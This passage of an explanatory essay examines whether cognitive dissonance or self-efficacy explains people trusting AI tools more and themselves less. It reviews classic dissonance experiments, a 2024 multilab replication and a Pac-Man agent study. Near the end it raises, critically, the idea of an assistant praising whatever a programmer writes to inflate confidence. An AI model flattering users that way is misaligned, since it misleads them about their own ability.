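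This belief could conflict with the machine's performance. If the essay needs her, it should be worse without her, yet the chatbot's version is fine. That broken expectation is enough to cause dissonance in Festinger's original theory, but not in the New Look, because she isn't responsible for how well the chatbot writes.

Her belief that a competent writer writes her own conclusion could also conflict with her choice to let the chatbot write it. Under the New Look, this could produce dissonance too, provided she could have foreseen the result and regards it as unwanted, for example because the essay no longer feels like hers.

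Trusting a chatbot reduces the dissonance people feel about relying on it, because its quality is a reason for having used it, much as twenty dollars was a reason for having lied. Suppose a user's belief in her own competence has a weight of 6, and the deadline and the chatbot's quality each have a weight of 2. The dissonance ratio is 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6. If she comes to think much better of the chatbot and its weight rises to 8, the ratio drops to 6 / (6 + 10), or about 0.38. If her opinion of the chatbot stays the same but the weight of her belief in her own competence drops to 2, the ratio is 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.33.

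So rising trust and falling self-confidence can relieve the same discomfort, and a writer who has experienced one change has less need for the other. This complicates the dissonance explanation, which can account for either change but also suggests that, other things being equal, people who gain the most trust should lose the least confidence.

Research on choices suggests how trust in a machine and confidence in one's own work could change together. Festinger describes an experiment in which Jon Jecker asked high-school girls to rate 12 hit records and then choose one of two that they liked moderately. Girls who received only the record they chose then rated it higher and the rejected one lower, when the two changes were measured together. Ratings did not change systematically among girls who received both records or were still waiting to find out whether they would. According to dissonance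 theory, choosing one record makes the good points of the other dissonant, and people reduce the dissonance by widening the gap between how much they like the two.

A writer might likewise choose a chatbot's version of a conclusion over her own. To feel comfortable with the choice, she finds more to admire in the chatbot's version and more to dislike in hers. After many such choices, she could trust the chatbot more and herself less. If dissonance explains this change, close choices should have the largest effect, because choosing a much better conclusion needs no justification. If she is instead learning how her work compares with the chatbot's, the effect should be largest when the chatbot is plainly better, because she then has more reason to revise her opinion of herself.

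However, Jecker's participants hadn't recorded the songs they rejected. The writer could think less of a paragraph she discarded without thinking less of her ability to write.

### The ways out

Even when reliance on a machine does cause dissonance, a fall in self-confidence is only one of several ways to relieve it.

- The writer can lower her view of herself. If she was never any good at conclusions, giving this one to the chatbot was sensible.
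- She can run down the machine by deciding that its conclusion is glib. This helps if she was troubled that it did well without her. If she was troubled by her own reliance, it makes things worse, because she has now relied on something glib.
- She can play down the task. Conclusions are a formality, and nobody reads them.
- She can deny responsibility by telling herself that the deadline gave her no choice, or that her editor expects everyone to use a chatbot.
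- She can think better of the machine, write the next conclusion herself, or remember that she is good at something else.

Only the first of these ways to reduce dissonance lowers her self-confidence. Disparaging the machine lowers her trust in it, which is the reverse of the pattern to explain. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that she will change something, but it predicts that trust and self-confidence will diverge only if the researcher can explain why she chooses the first option over another.

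There is some reason to expect her to explain the inconsistency without lowering her opinion of her writing. Gawronski and Strack describe work by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird suggesting that people are more inclined to explain how an inconsistency arose than to revise the beliefs that produced it. She might tell herself, for example, that she was in a hurry.

### Why lowering one's self-view is surprising

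In most of the revised theories, people reduce dissonance to keep a good opinion of themselves. In Aronson's account, the student in the 1959 experiment changes his mind about the pegs so that he can still see himself as a decent person. He could also have resolved the inconsistency by concluding that he was a liar, but he would then have given up the belief that the theory expects him to defend. In Steele's theory, lowering one's self-view helps even less, because the discomfort came from the threat to that view.

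Festinger's original theory does not assume that people prefer flattering beliefs, but it leads to a similar expectation because some beliefs are more resistant to change than others. A writer's belief in her ability may fit with years of finished essays, praise from editors and perhaps her choice of career. Her opinion of a chatbot she started using last month has much less support, so it should change first.

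Still, she might lower her view of herself when she can't easily reduce the dissonance in other ways. It is hard to criticize a machine that has just outscored her, play down an essay that decides her degree, or deny a choice that she plainly made. It is also easier to give up a narrow or weakly held belief, such as a new writer's hope that she has a talent for dialogue.

Giving up a narrow belief about oneself can protect a broader one. If the writer decides that she can't write conclusions, she can see herself as someone who knows her limits and makes good decisions about them. Her self-efficacy for writing conclusions would then fall while her self-esteem stayed the same or rose.

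The need for consistency may also stop people's low opinion of themselves from improving. Greenwald and Ronis quote the psychologist Carl Rogers, who wrote in 1951 that people find it nearly as difficult to accept a perception that would improve their self-concept as one that would damage it. If a writer who has always thought herself hopeless produces a fine essay with a chatbot, she can remain consistent by giving the chatbot all the credit. Her trust in the chatbot then rises without any change in her self-confidence.

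### What a dissonance explanation has to establish

Before attributing a fall in self-confidence to dissonance, a researcher should have evidence that:

1. The person believed beforehand that she was competent and that the task needed her.
2. She then did or saw something that conflicts with this belief. The researcher should specify the conflicting cognitions in advance, because it is nearly always possible to find a pair afterwards.
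3. She chose to rely on the machine without a large reward or strong pressure and, in the New Look version, could have foreseen a result she didn't want.
4. She felt discomfort before her self-rating fell, and the discomfort came from the inconsistency and not from something else, such as a ticking clock.
5. Her discomfort eased after she lowered her view of herself.
6. She did not relieve it mainly in other ways. To check this, the researcher has to measure her opinion of the machine, how much the task matters to her and how responsible she feels.
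7. Her ratings of unrelated things did not fall as well, since a general drop would suggest tiredness or a bad mood.

A self-standards explanation also requires evidence of which standard she had in mind.

The clearest way to test dissonance theory against self-efficacy theory is to compare writers who choose to use a chatbot with writers who are required to. Self-efficacy theory predicts that both groups will lose about as much confidence, provided the chatbot does as much of the work and gets as much of the credit in each group. Dissonance theory predicts a smaller loss for writers who are required to use it, because the requirement gives them a good excuse.

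The two theories also differ on who should lose the most confidence. Beginners should lose the most according to self-efficacy theory, while in dissonance theory it should be those who expected the most of themselves, provided that people are judging themselves by personal standards. A writer who never thought she could write a good conclusion feels no conflict when she hands it over to a machine. If people are thinking of what anyone should do, self-esteem should make no difference. If they are thinking of their other good qualities, people with low self-esteem should lose more confidence.

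Even when writers judge themselves by a personal standard, the most confident may not show the largest fall in confidence. They have the most dissonance to relieve, but if their confidence rests on a long record of success, it is also the hardest belief to change, so they may think better of the chatbot instead. The largest fall should be in people who are confident without much experience. Ordinary learning also predicts a large fall in many of these people, because they are often overconfident and have the most to correct. But someone who is simply learning how well she writes should learn as much from a chatbot she has to use as from one she chose.

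## Laboratory tests of dissonance and self-esteem without machines

Dissonance theory predicts that people who choose to rely on a machine will lose more confidence than people who have to. Predictions of this kind come from experiments without machines, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who felt free to refuse changed their minds more than students who didn't. In 2024 researchers from 39 laboratories published the largest of these experiments so far, and freedom to refuse made no difference to how much students' opinions changed. Tests of the self-standards model use the same kind of essay, so the result matters for that model too.

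### Three experiments on self-standards

Stone tested whether self-esteem matters only when people judge themselves by their own standards. In his first experiment, participants wrote an essay against their own views. He then brought personal standards to mind for some of them, normative standards for others and no standards for the rest. Among people thinking of personal standards, those with high self-esteem changed their attitudes more than those with low self-esteem. In the other two groups, self-esteem made no difference.

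The group without a reminder is the most useful comparison for research on AI, because experimenters don't usually remind people of a standard before they use a chatbot. If Stone's result holds in general, self-esteem should make no difference to how such people respond, unless the task itself gets them thinking about what they expect of themselves. (A writing test might well do that.)

In Stone's second experiment, low self-esteem reduced attitude change only in people who were also certain of their view of themselves, and only when they had personal standards in mind. This makes sense if dissonance comes from a broken expectation, because behaving badly may surprise someone who only suspects that she does so, but not someone who is sure of it.

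Stone and Cooper tested what happens when people think about their good qualities after acting against their views. Participants chose to write an essay they disagreed with, and were then prompted to think about positive qualities relevant to what they had done, irrelevant positive qualities, or neutral ones. People with high self-esteem changed their attitudes more than people with low self-esteem when the qualities were relevant, and less when they were irrelevant. Self-esteem made no difference when the qualities were neutral. The first two findings together are better evidence for the model than either would be alone, because Aronson's and Steele's theories each predict only one of them.

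However, the groups were small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists 172 people in eight conditions for Stone's first experiment and 155 in eight for Stone and Cooper's, or about 20 per condition. Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. One estimate of the typical d in social psychology is 0.43. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a researcher needs 86 people in each group. With 20, the chance is about one in four. Testing the self-standards model also involves checking whether one difference is larger than another, which takes even more people. So either these effects are unusually large, or the experimenters were somewhat lucky to detect them.

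All three experiments measured attitudes to the topic of an essay, not people's confidence in their own ability.

### People who expected to fail and then did well

An older experiment dealt more directly with beliefs about ability. Aronson and Carlsmith (1962), in *Performance expectancy as a determinant of actual performance*, gave students a supposed test of social sensitivity, in which they had to pick out people with schizophrenia from photographs. The experimenters made up the scores. Over the first four rounds, some students got good scores and others got bad ones. In the fifth round, some students in each group got the kind of score they had come to expect and the others got the opposite. The experimenter then made an excuse to have everyone repeat the fifth round.

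Students who had expected to fail but did well changed more of their answers than students who had expected to do well and did. These changes were likely to bring their scores back down to the level they were used to. If people simply want to succeed, the students who had expected to fail should have kept their answers. This is the best-known classic evidence that people will defend a low view of their own ability even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

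Later researchers had mixed results with this experiment, and several failed to reproduce the effect. Timothy Brock and colleagues published seven studies of it in 1965. In a later version that recorded bodily responses, dissonance was related to changes in heart rate but not to skin conductance, although the researchers had predicted both. The students may have changed answers because they had forgotten them rather than because of dissonance, and an unexpected score may make people more likely to forget.

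Even if the original result is right, it applies to people who already had a low opinion of their ability and doesn't explain why a confident writer would start to doubt herself. Students who expected to do well and then got a bad score also changed many of their answers, presumably because they wanted a better score. In both cases, students acted as if they were trying to bring their scores back into line with their expectations, but for self-confidence to fall, the expectations themselves have to change.

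### The 2024 replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* on an experiment that Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published in 1983. Croyle and Cooper divided 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol at their university into three groups of ten. Students who freely agreed to argue for the ban changed their attitudes more than students who were told to argue for it or who freely argued against it. The effect size was 2.40. Two meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments had found average effects of only 0.81 and 0.51, so Vaidis and colleagues expected a smaller effect than Croyle and Cooper's.

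They recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries, working in 14 languages. At most of the laboratories, students filled in a survey at least a week before the experiment. The survey included a question about whether their university should raise tuition fees. Students in Bergen were asked about harder exams instead, and those in Tehran about 6 a.m. classes. When the students came in, they read that a university committee was considering a large fee increase and wanted their help.

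The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. The choice group read a request to write arguments for the fee increase. An experimenter then told them that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing and gave them a form to sign. The no-choice group read the same request, but the experimenter just told them to begin. The neutral group was as free to refuse as the choice group, but wrote about other topics that future committees should look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, and then rated their agreement with the fee increase from 1 to 9.

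Many earlier experiments had no neutral group. They compared people who chose to write an essay against their own views with people who had to write one, and both groups might have felt some dissonance. With a neutral group, the researchers could measure the effect of the essay separately from the effect of choice.

They excluded some participants, mainly students who had guessed the purpose of the experiment or wouldn't be at the same university the following year. They also excluded one laboratory with too many refusals and disrupted sessions. This left 3,822 people in the main analysis. The comparison with the earlier survey used only the 2,724 who had answered that survey.

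| Average rating | Choice, essay for the increase | No choice, essay for the increase | Choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreement with the increase afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

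The choice group felt about two points freer to decline than the no-choice group, so the manipulation worked. But the two groups' attitudes afterwards were almost the same (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The difference in how much their attitudes had changed since the survey was also close to zero, and the top of its confidence interval was 0.11, much smaller than 0.51, the lower of the two meta-analyses' estimates.

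The essay itself did make a difference, as the choice group agreed with the fee increase more than the neutral group did (d = 0.26). Most students still remained firmly against it. The neutral group's agreement had also risen by 0.47 points since the survey. So nearly half of the one-point change among students who argued for the increase would probably have happened without that essay.

Vaidis and colleagues found that effect sizes did not vary significantly between laboratories. They also tried excluding people who had refused to write or had ignored the instructions, as earlier researchers usually did. This practice can exaggerate attitude change by removing the people least likely to change their minds. Even with these exclusions, choice had no significant effect.

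Jeff Stone, who developed the self-standards model with Cooper, co-authored the replication. His university recruited 225 of the participants, more than the 172 in his first experiment on self-standards. Several of the laboratories had also found the classic effect before, so the replication was not only the work of outsiders who doubted the theory. But the researchers didn't measure self-esteem or prompt participants to think about particular standards, so they didn't test the self-standards model directly.

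### Did discomfort change people's minds?

Students who argued for the fee increase felt more uncomfortable than the neutral group (d = 0.22 for the choice group) and clearly more conflicted (d = 0.58). They therefore had the feelings that dissonance theory describes, at least to some extent. Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay's effect on attitudes "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory.

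It is less clear that the discomfort caused the change. If it had, the difference in attitudes between the choice and neutral groups should have shrunk when researchers adjusted for how uncomfortable people felt. Instead, the difference grew from 0.46 points to 0.51, and to 0.63 when they adjusted for feelings of conflict. Within the choice group, students who felt worse agreed less with the fee increase. Perhaps those who had changed their minds felt better by the time they answered the questions. Or perhaps the students who most hated higher fees felt worst about defending them and were the hardest to persuade.

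Two older theories explain attitude change without appealing to discomfort. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes by observing their own behavior, so a student who has argued for higher fees concludes that she can't be entirely against them. In the self-persuasion account, students think of good arguments for higher fees and are convinced by them. Vaidis and colleagues regard the discomfort as evidence against self-perception, but acknowledge they can't rule out self-persuasion. People can feel bad while writing an essay and still change their minds because of the arguments in it.

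In the same way, a writer who explains to colleagues why a chatbot writes better introductions than she does may persuade herself to believe it more strongly, whether or not she feels any discomfort.

### The critics and the reply

Dissonance researchers Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that the no-choice group had too much choice. Its average rating of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale, so many of its students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. In that case, the experiment compared people who had a lot of freedom with people who had a moderate amount.

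Sleegers and colleagues, replying for the replication team, compared this rating with those from 61 earlier studies that reported how free people felt, and agreed that it was higher than usual. But in nine of those studies, people in the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. The theory also doesn't specify how little freedom people must feel for dissonance to disappear, or whether its effect grows gradually as people feel freer or appears all at once. They accepted that the high rating made some scepticism about the replication reasonable, but didn't think it fully explained the result.

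In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the same data using how free people said they felt rather than which group they were in. Among people who had argued for the fee increase, only those who reported high freedom moved their attitudes towards the essay. This fits the original theory, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they could not randomly assign people to feel free. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free when writing the essay and also been less willing to change their minds. In the neutral group, people who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

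The random assignment is better evidence. Being assigned to the choice group made people feel about two points freer on a nine-point scale, but their attitudes were no different. If attitude change rose steadily with the feeling of freedom, the choice group's attitudes should have changed at least somewhat more. The reanalysis and the replication are easier to reconcile if freedom matters only above a threshold, but a researcher would need to predict that threshold and test it in a new experiment.

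The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the pandemic or a nervous experimenter gave students another explanation for their discomfort, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the start made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, the effect of the essay should have disappeared too. They added that if a short task beforehand can remove dissonance, it should rarely occur in everyday life, where people are nearly always doing something. That last point matters for people who use AI at work, because they usually turn to it in the middle of other tasks.

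In 2025 the Harmon-Joneses and three colleagues published broader advice on laboratory methods in *Valid replications require valid methods*. Replication Index objected in *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?* that if small differences in procedure can eliminate an effect, the original experiments should often have failed too. Yet psychology journals have published remarkably few failures.

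The older dissonance experiments are a weak basis for rejecting the new one. Sleegers and colleagues examined about a hundred of them, including Stone's first experiment and Stone and Cooper's, and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. None had the 86 people per condition needed to reliably detect an effect of typical size, and none was preregistered, which would have committed the researchers in advance to their hypotheses and analyses. If most experiments were too small to reliably detect a typical effect but nearly all the published ones found an effect, other researchers probably have unpublished failures.

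Even if the average effect is near zero, dissonance could still affect some kinds of people. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* plans to test this in the same data, using responses from 3,822 people in 18 countries. Self-construal is how people define themselves, for example as independent individuals or through their relationships with others. The three hypotheses are that dissonance effects will be stronger in people who see themselves as more independent, in more individualistic countries, and in countries where people see themselves as more independent on average. The paper describes the planned analysis and has no results yet. The results will concern how people define themselves, not how highly they value themselves.

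### What a dissonance explanation may still assume

A researcher can still assume that people feel some conflict when they act against their views and that their attitudes may shift slightly towards what they have done, but not that the conflict causes the shift.

The researcher also can't assume that free choice increases the effect. This is a particular problem for the New Look, in which people feel dissonance only when they are responsible for an unwanted result. It is a smaller problem for Festinger's original theory, which still predicts that having no choice should reduce dissonance, because it is a good reason for writing the essay, much as twenty dollars was a good reason for lying.

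The result also weakens the best test for separating dissonance from self-efficacy theory, which is to compare writers who choose to use a chatbot with writers who have to. A larger loss of confidence among the writers who choose it would still support dissonance. But if both groups lost the same amount, the finding would be hard to interpret, because choice also made no difference in the kind of experiment for which psychologists developed the prediction that it would.

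The self-standards model is a hypothesis with promising but limited support. A study of AI users could test it by prompting people to think of different standards, but it would need many more people than the original experiments had. If relying on a machine had as large an effect as the essay did in the replication, researchers would need about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether self-esteem changes the effect would take even more people.

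In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues consider induced hypocrisy a promising way to study dissonance, as an alternative to asking people to write essays they disagree with. Participants argue for a standard they accept and then recall times when they failed to meet it. Compared with writing an essay about tuition fees, this is closer to the situation of a writer who values doing her own work but relies on a chatbot. Researchers could ask writers to explain why authors should write their own conclusions, have half of them recall conclusions they had left to a chatbot, and then measure how confident they all are that they could write a conclusion alone.

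## An experiment with a game-playing agent and time pressure

The classic dissonance experiments measured people's attitudes to dull tasks or tuition fees, not their confidence in their own work. In an experiment by Shajari and colleagues, 30 students played Pac-Man alone and then gave advice to an AI agent while it played. Most students ended up trusting the agent, but some said that their self-confidence had dropped. Shajari and colleagues suggest dissonance as an explanation and cite Stone and Cooper's self-standards model in support.

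### Playing alone, then with an agent

The students were senior undergraduates and postgraduates in computing at McMaster University in Canada. Each played Pac-Man alone for five minutes and then filled in a questionnaire about AI agents in general. The agent then took over the controls. The researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which moves earn rewards. They describe it as reasonably trained. About every 50 steps, the agent prompted the student for advice, and the student pressed an arrow key to suggest a direction.

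Students played with the agent for two five-minute rounds. In one, they had unlimited time to answer each prompt. In the other, the agent ignored any advice that took longer than five seconds. Fifteen students started with the unlimited round, and the other fifteen started with the timed one. Then everyone filled in a second questionnaire, this time about the agent. The student with the highest combined score, from playing alone and with the agent, won a book. The researchers offered the prize so that students would have something to lose by trusting the agent.

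Beforehand, 6 of the 30 students (20%) agreed with the statement "In general, I trust AI agents". Afterwards, 21 (70%) agreed with "I trust this particular AI agent". Sixteen students who had been neutral or distrustful came to trust the agent. Four neutral students became distrustful, and one of the six who had trusted AI agents in general didn't trust this one.

Ten of the 15 students who had unlimited time first ended up trusting the agent, as did 11 of the 15 who had the time limit first. But the two groups answered very differently about self-confidence. Among students who had the time limit first, 8 agreed that their self-confidence had decreased, 3 were neutral and 4 disagreed. Among those who had unlimited time first, none agreed, 3 were neutral and 12 disagreed.

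### Could chance explain the difference?

Shajari and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the answers with those we would expect if the order of the rounds made no difference. Eight students in all reported losing self-confidence, so we would expect four in each group. The table gives the expected numbers in brackets.

| | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit second | 0 (4) | 3 (3) | 12 (8) |
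| Time limit first | 8 (4) | 3 (3) | 4 (8) |

For each cell, the test squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The sum is:

χ² = 16/4 + 0/3 + 16/8 + 16/4 + 0/3 + 16/8 = 12.00

If order made no difference, a χ² value at least this high would occur in about one in 400 experiments (p = 0.002). Cramér's V converts the result to a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). With two groups, V is √(χ²/n), where n is the number of people. Here it is √(12/30), or 0.63, which Shajari and colleagues describe as a strong association.

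The chi-square test is an approximation that works badly when the expected counts are small. A common rule of thumb is that no more than a fifth of them should be below five, and here four of the six are. But an exact test, which doesn't rely on the approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the same table. Shajari and colleagues also report answers to a dozen items from the second questionnaire, and comparing two groups on that many items will sometimes show a difference by chance. Multiplying the original p-value by 12, a standard correction, still leaves it at about 0.03.

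So chance is not a good explanation for the difference between the groups, provided they were alike to begin with. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers assigned students to the two orders at random. The researchers also didn't ask about self-confidence at the start, so they can't check whether the second group was already less confident.

### What the questionnaires measured

The rise in trust is hard to interpret because the first question was about AI agents in general and the later one was about a single agent that plays Pac-Man. A student might distrust AI agents in general because some send emails and spend money, yet trust an agent that can do no worse than lose a game.

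The students' other answers fit this explanation. Shajari and colleagues also asked about several things that researchers regard as elements of trust, and these ratings hardly changed. Agreement rose by 6 percentage points for dependability, 10 for predictability, 13 for sharing the user's goals and 6 for transparency, and it fell from 90% to 87% for ease of use. Shajari and colleagues suggest that they may have picked the wrong elements, or that current lists don't capture what causes trust. But trust, unlike predictability, also depends on what a person has to lose. If the second question made students think of a less risky agent, their trust could rise sharply while the other ratings hardly changed. Some of the rise in trust is probably real, though, since 20 of the 30 students agreed that watching the agent had made them more confident in it.

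The evidence on self-confidence comes from one item that students answered once, at the end, when they had to remember how confident they had been earlier. Students who disagreed that their confidence had decreased may have felt as confident as before or more confident, and the item doesn't distinguish the two. They had also just played the game themselves and then advised an agent, so they may have been rating their skill at either task, or themselves in general.

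The item was one of several about time pressure, which suggests another reading. Students who had the time limit first answered just after finishing the unlimited round. Comparing the two rounds, they may have noticed how unsure the time limit had made them feel. If so, they were describing how they felt ten minutes earlier, not a lasting loss of confidence.

Even if we take the answers at face value, 8 of the 30 students reported a loss of confidence and 16 denied one, so the title *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* describes a minority. In the group that faced the time limit first, 11 of 15 trusted the agent at the end and 8 of 15 reported a loss, so at least four students both trusted the agent and lost confidence by their own account. Shajari and colleagues don't report whether those students' trust had risen.

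### A difference of order

Shajari and colleagues conclude that time-pressured prompting lowers self-confidence. But both groups prompted under time pressure for five minutes, so the study compared having the time limit first with having it second. To measure the effect of the time limit itself, they would have needed a group that never had one. They come close to acknowledging that they tested order when they attribute the loss of confidence to "unprepared urgency" and suggest that the sequence of rounds may explain it.

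The experiment can't show that time pressure leaves trust unchanged, which is what the paper's abstract claims. Trust was similar in the two groups, but both had the same amount of time pressure, only in a different order. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference.

Of the fifteen students who faced the time limit second, ten trusted the agent at the end, and none reported a loss of self-confidence. Rising trust alone is therefore not enough to produce the loss. If trust contributes at all, it does so only in combination with another factor, such as a bad start.

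### Time pressure as a cause

Time pressure can lower confidence even when no machine is involved. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, 295 students in France tried 18 puzzles that involved picking the figure that completed a pattern. They were randomly assigned a limit of 10 minutes, 20 minutes or no limit, and after each puzzle they rated how sure they were of their answer from 0 to 100%. Time pressure lowered both their accuracy and their confidence. One explanation is that people gather evidence until they have enough to choose an answer, and settle for less evidence when they are in a hurry, which makes their answers worse and their lower confidence justified.

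van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, found a similar pattern among 109 medical students, doctors and nurses. These people answered 16 clinical questions from memory, and then again with three, six or nine minutes to search the medical literature for each. When they felt they had plenty of time, they got 65% of the answers right, compared with 41% when they felt short of it, and their confidence was 46% higher. However, this comparison depends on how rushed people felt and not on how many minutes they had. A hard question could make someone feel rushed and also make them doubt their answer. The questions on which people felt short of time do seem to have been slightly harder, as they had answered 31% of them correctly from memory, against 36% of the others.

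Time pressure doesn't always lower confidence. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, it made experienced nurses and students less confident about difficult cases but more confident about easy ones, with no significant effect overall. It isn't obvious which kind of case a Pac-Man prompt resembles. Five seconds seems like plenty of time to choose a direction, especially for students who had just spent five minutes steering in real time. But a student who has been watching the game has to work out what is happening before she can give advice. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* also reviews research suggesting that people may do worse merely because they feel rushed. Shajari and colleagues recorded the game scores but don't report them or say how many prompts students missed. If the students who lost confidence had given poor advice,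 their doubt may have been accurate.

Time pressure can also make people rely on machines more. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Both times, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, their reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. But their average confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.30 out of 5 when they worked alone to 3.64 with the AI.

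In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw the decision of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds, and on 14.8% after seeing them for ten. This was partly because their first answers were less accurate after two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often. Yet their confidence was about the same whatever the time limit.

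So in both experiments, people in a hurry relied more on the machine, but neither found that their self-confidence fell as their reliance grew. (Nor does pressure always have the same effect on how well people use advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and pressure, including bonuses for quick correct answers, made their use of an AI's advice better in some conditions and worse in others.)

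None of this explains why it mattered when students faced the time limit. Self-efficacy theory does, without needing dissonance. According to *Self-Efficacy (Part 1)*, failures do the most damage before a person has a firm belief in their ability. Students who started with unlimited time could practise giving advice and see it work, so a few missed prompts later should not have bothered them much. For those who started with the time limit, missed prompts may have been their first experience of the job. Shajari and colleagues similarly suggest that the unhurried round may have let students understand what they contributed and value themselves accordingly.

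### Two uses of dissonance

Shajari and colleagues use dissonance theory in two places, with cause and effect in a different order each time.

When they discuss the results for trust, they suggest that rising trust combined with falling self-confidence may lead to dissonance, which may then harm people's self-image, self-efficacy and self-esteem. In this version, self-confidence falls before the dissonance begins, so dissonance can't have caused the fall.

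Later in the paper, they suggest that rushing students without preparation challenged the students' belief that they were "a useful party" in the work. The students may have responded by changing that belief, which showed up as lower self-confidence. In this explanation, dissonance comes first, and students relieve it by losing confidence.

The two versions make opposite predictions about discomfort. If the divergence causes dissonance, students should feel worse once their self-confidence has fallen, but if they lower their self-confidence to resolve dissonance, they should feel better. Shajari and colleagues did not measure discomfort, so their data can't support one version over the other.

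The first version also lacks a conflict between cognitions. A student can trust the agent and doubt herself without dissonance unless she also holds another belief, for example that a computing student ought to beat a program at Pac-Man. Even then, the theory suggests she would try to relieve the discomfort, and it is hard to see how losing self-esteem would do that. Shajari and colleagues cite the self-standards model here, but that model describes how self-esteem affects dissonance, so it doesn't predict that dissonance will lower self-esteem.

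The second version is much closer to Festinger's idea, because it includes a belief and an event that could contradict it. A student might think that the agent needs her, and then see it carry on without waiting for her answer. But the researchers didn't ask students beforehand whether they expected to be useful. Afterwards, 20 of the 30 agreed that the interaction had improved the agent's performance. The eight who lost confidence may all have been among the other ten, but the paper doesn't compare the two answers.

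Another difficulty is that both groups saw the agent carry on without them whenever they were too slow, yet only one group lost confidence. Perhaps the students who had unlimited time first already had plenty of evidence that they were useful, so a few missed prompts created little dissonance. But those first five minutes could just as easily have strengthened their belief that they were useful, so that the time limit created more dissonance. Since dissonance theory could explain a loss of confidence in either group, this result gives it little support.

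The students also had a good excuse for missing a prompt, because the researchers set the time limit. They could blame the five seconds and still think of themselves as useful. In most versions of dissonance theory, such an excuse should reduce the need to change a belief, and in the New Look version the students were barely responsible for what happened. This objection is weaker than it once would have been, because freedom to refuse made no difference in the large replication. The students could also have relieved dissonance in other ways, such as deciding that Pac-Man doesn't matter, but the researchers didn't ask about those.

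If students had simply been tired or in a bad mood by the end, they would probably have rated the agent lower too, but most of its ratings rose slightly. Shajari and colleagues measured neither self-esteem nor the standard students had in mind, so their data can't test the self-standards model. The second version of the dissonance explanation is a reasonable hypothesis that the experiment didn't test.

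### Anxiety about what AI can do

Shajari and colleagues offer another explanation, in which time pressure without training amplifies people's anxieties about AI. People often attribute human qualities to AI agents. They may then feel they are competing with a virtual person who is more capable than they are, and lose confidence.

Anxiety, like dissonance, appears in the paper as both a cause and an effect. In the introduction, rising trust and falling self-confidence may make users anxious, whereas in the discussion, anxiety lowers their self-confidence. Both could be true, but finding out would require measuring anxiety repeatedly, which this experiment did not do.

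The students' preferences are also evidence against the idea that the agent intimidated them. About three quarters rejected the suggestion that it should work without human interaction, and the proportion was slightly higher in the group that lost confidence (12 of 15, against 10 of 15). People who thought a program's abilities were far beyond their own would have less reason to insist on helping it. But people can also want to stay involved because they worry about becoming unnecessary.

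If students were anxious, dissonance isn't needed to explain the rest, because in Bandura's theory anxiety can lower self-efficacy by itself.

### Gradual introduction and self-efficacy as a software quality

Shajari and colleagues mainly recommend introducing people to AI systems gradually. For example, they suggest that an organisation could at first switch off an agent's ability to prompt its users, so that people can get used to it in their own time. They also recommend training people before they have to work with an AI under time pressure.

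This advice follows fairly directly from the difference between the two groups, and it holds whether dissonance, anxiety or early failure explains that difference. Practising before being rushed is also easy to arrange and unlikely to do harm. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, since the students answered the question minutes after playing. It also doesn't show whether people would regain their confidence anyway after a week with the agent.

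Shajari and colleagues also propose treating users' self-efficacy as a quality attribute of software, which developers would systematically assess and improve. They are particularly concerned with programmers, because modern programming tools already include AI assistants. They recommend measuring self-efficacy with validated psychological scales, preferably in studies that follow users over time. Their own study used a single item, and they acknowledge that something like the generalized self-efficacy scale would have been better. But a general scale could miss a loss of confidence in a specific skill, because a programmer could lose faith in her ability to debug without a machine and still believe just as strongly that she can cope with life's problems.

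Making self-efficacy a target is also risky, because the easiest way for a company to raise it would be to have the assistant praise whatever the programmer writes. If the aim is good work, developers should want users' confidence to match their ability, which for some users means lowering their confidence.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

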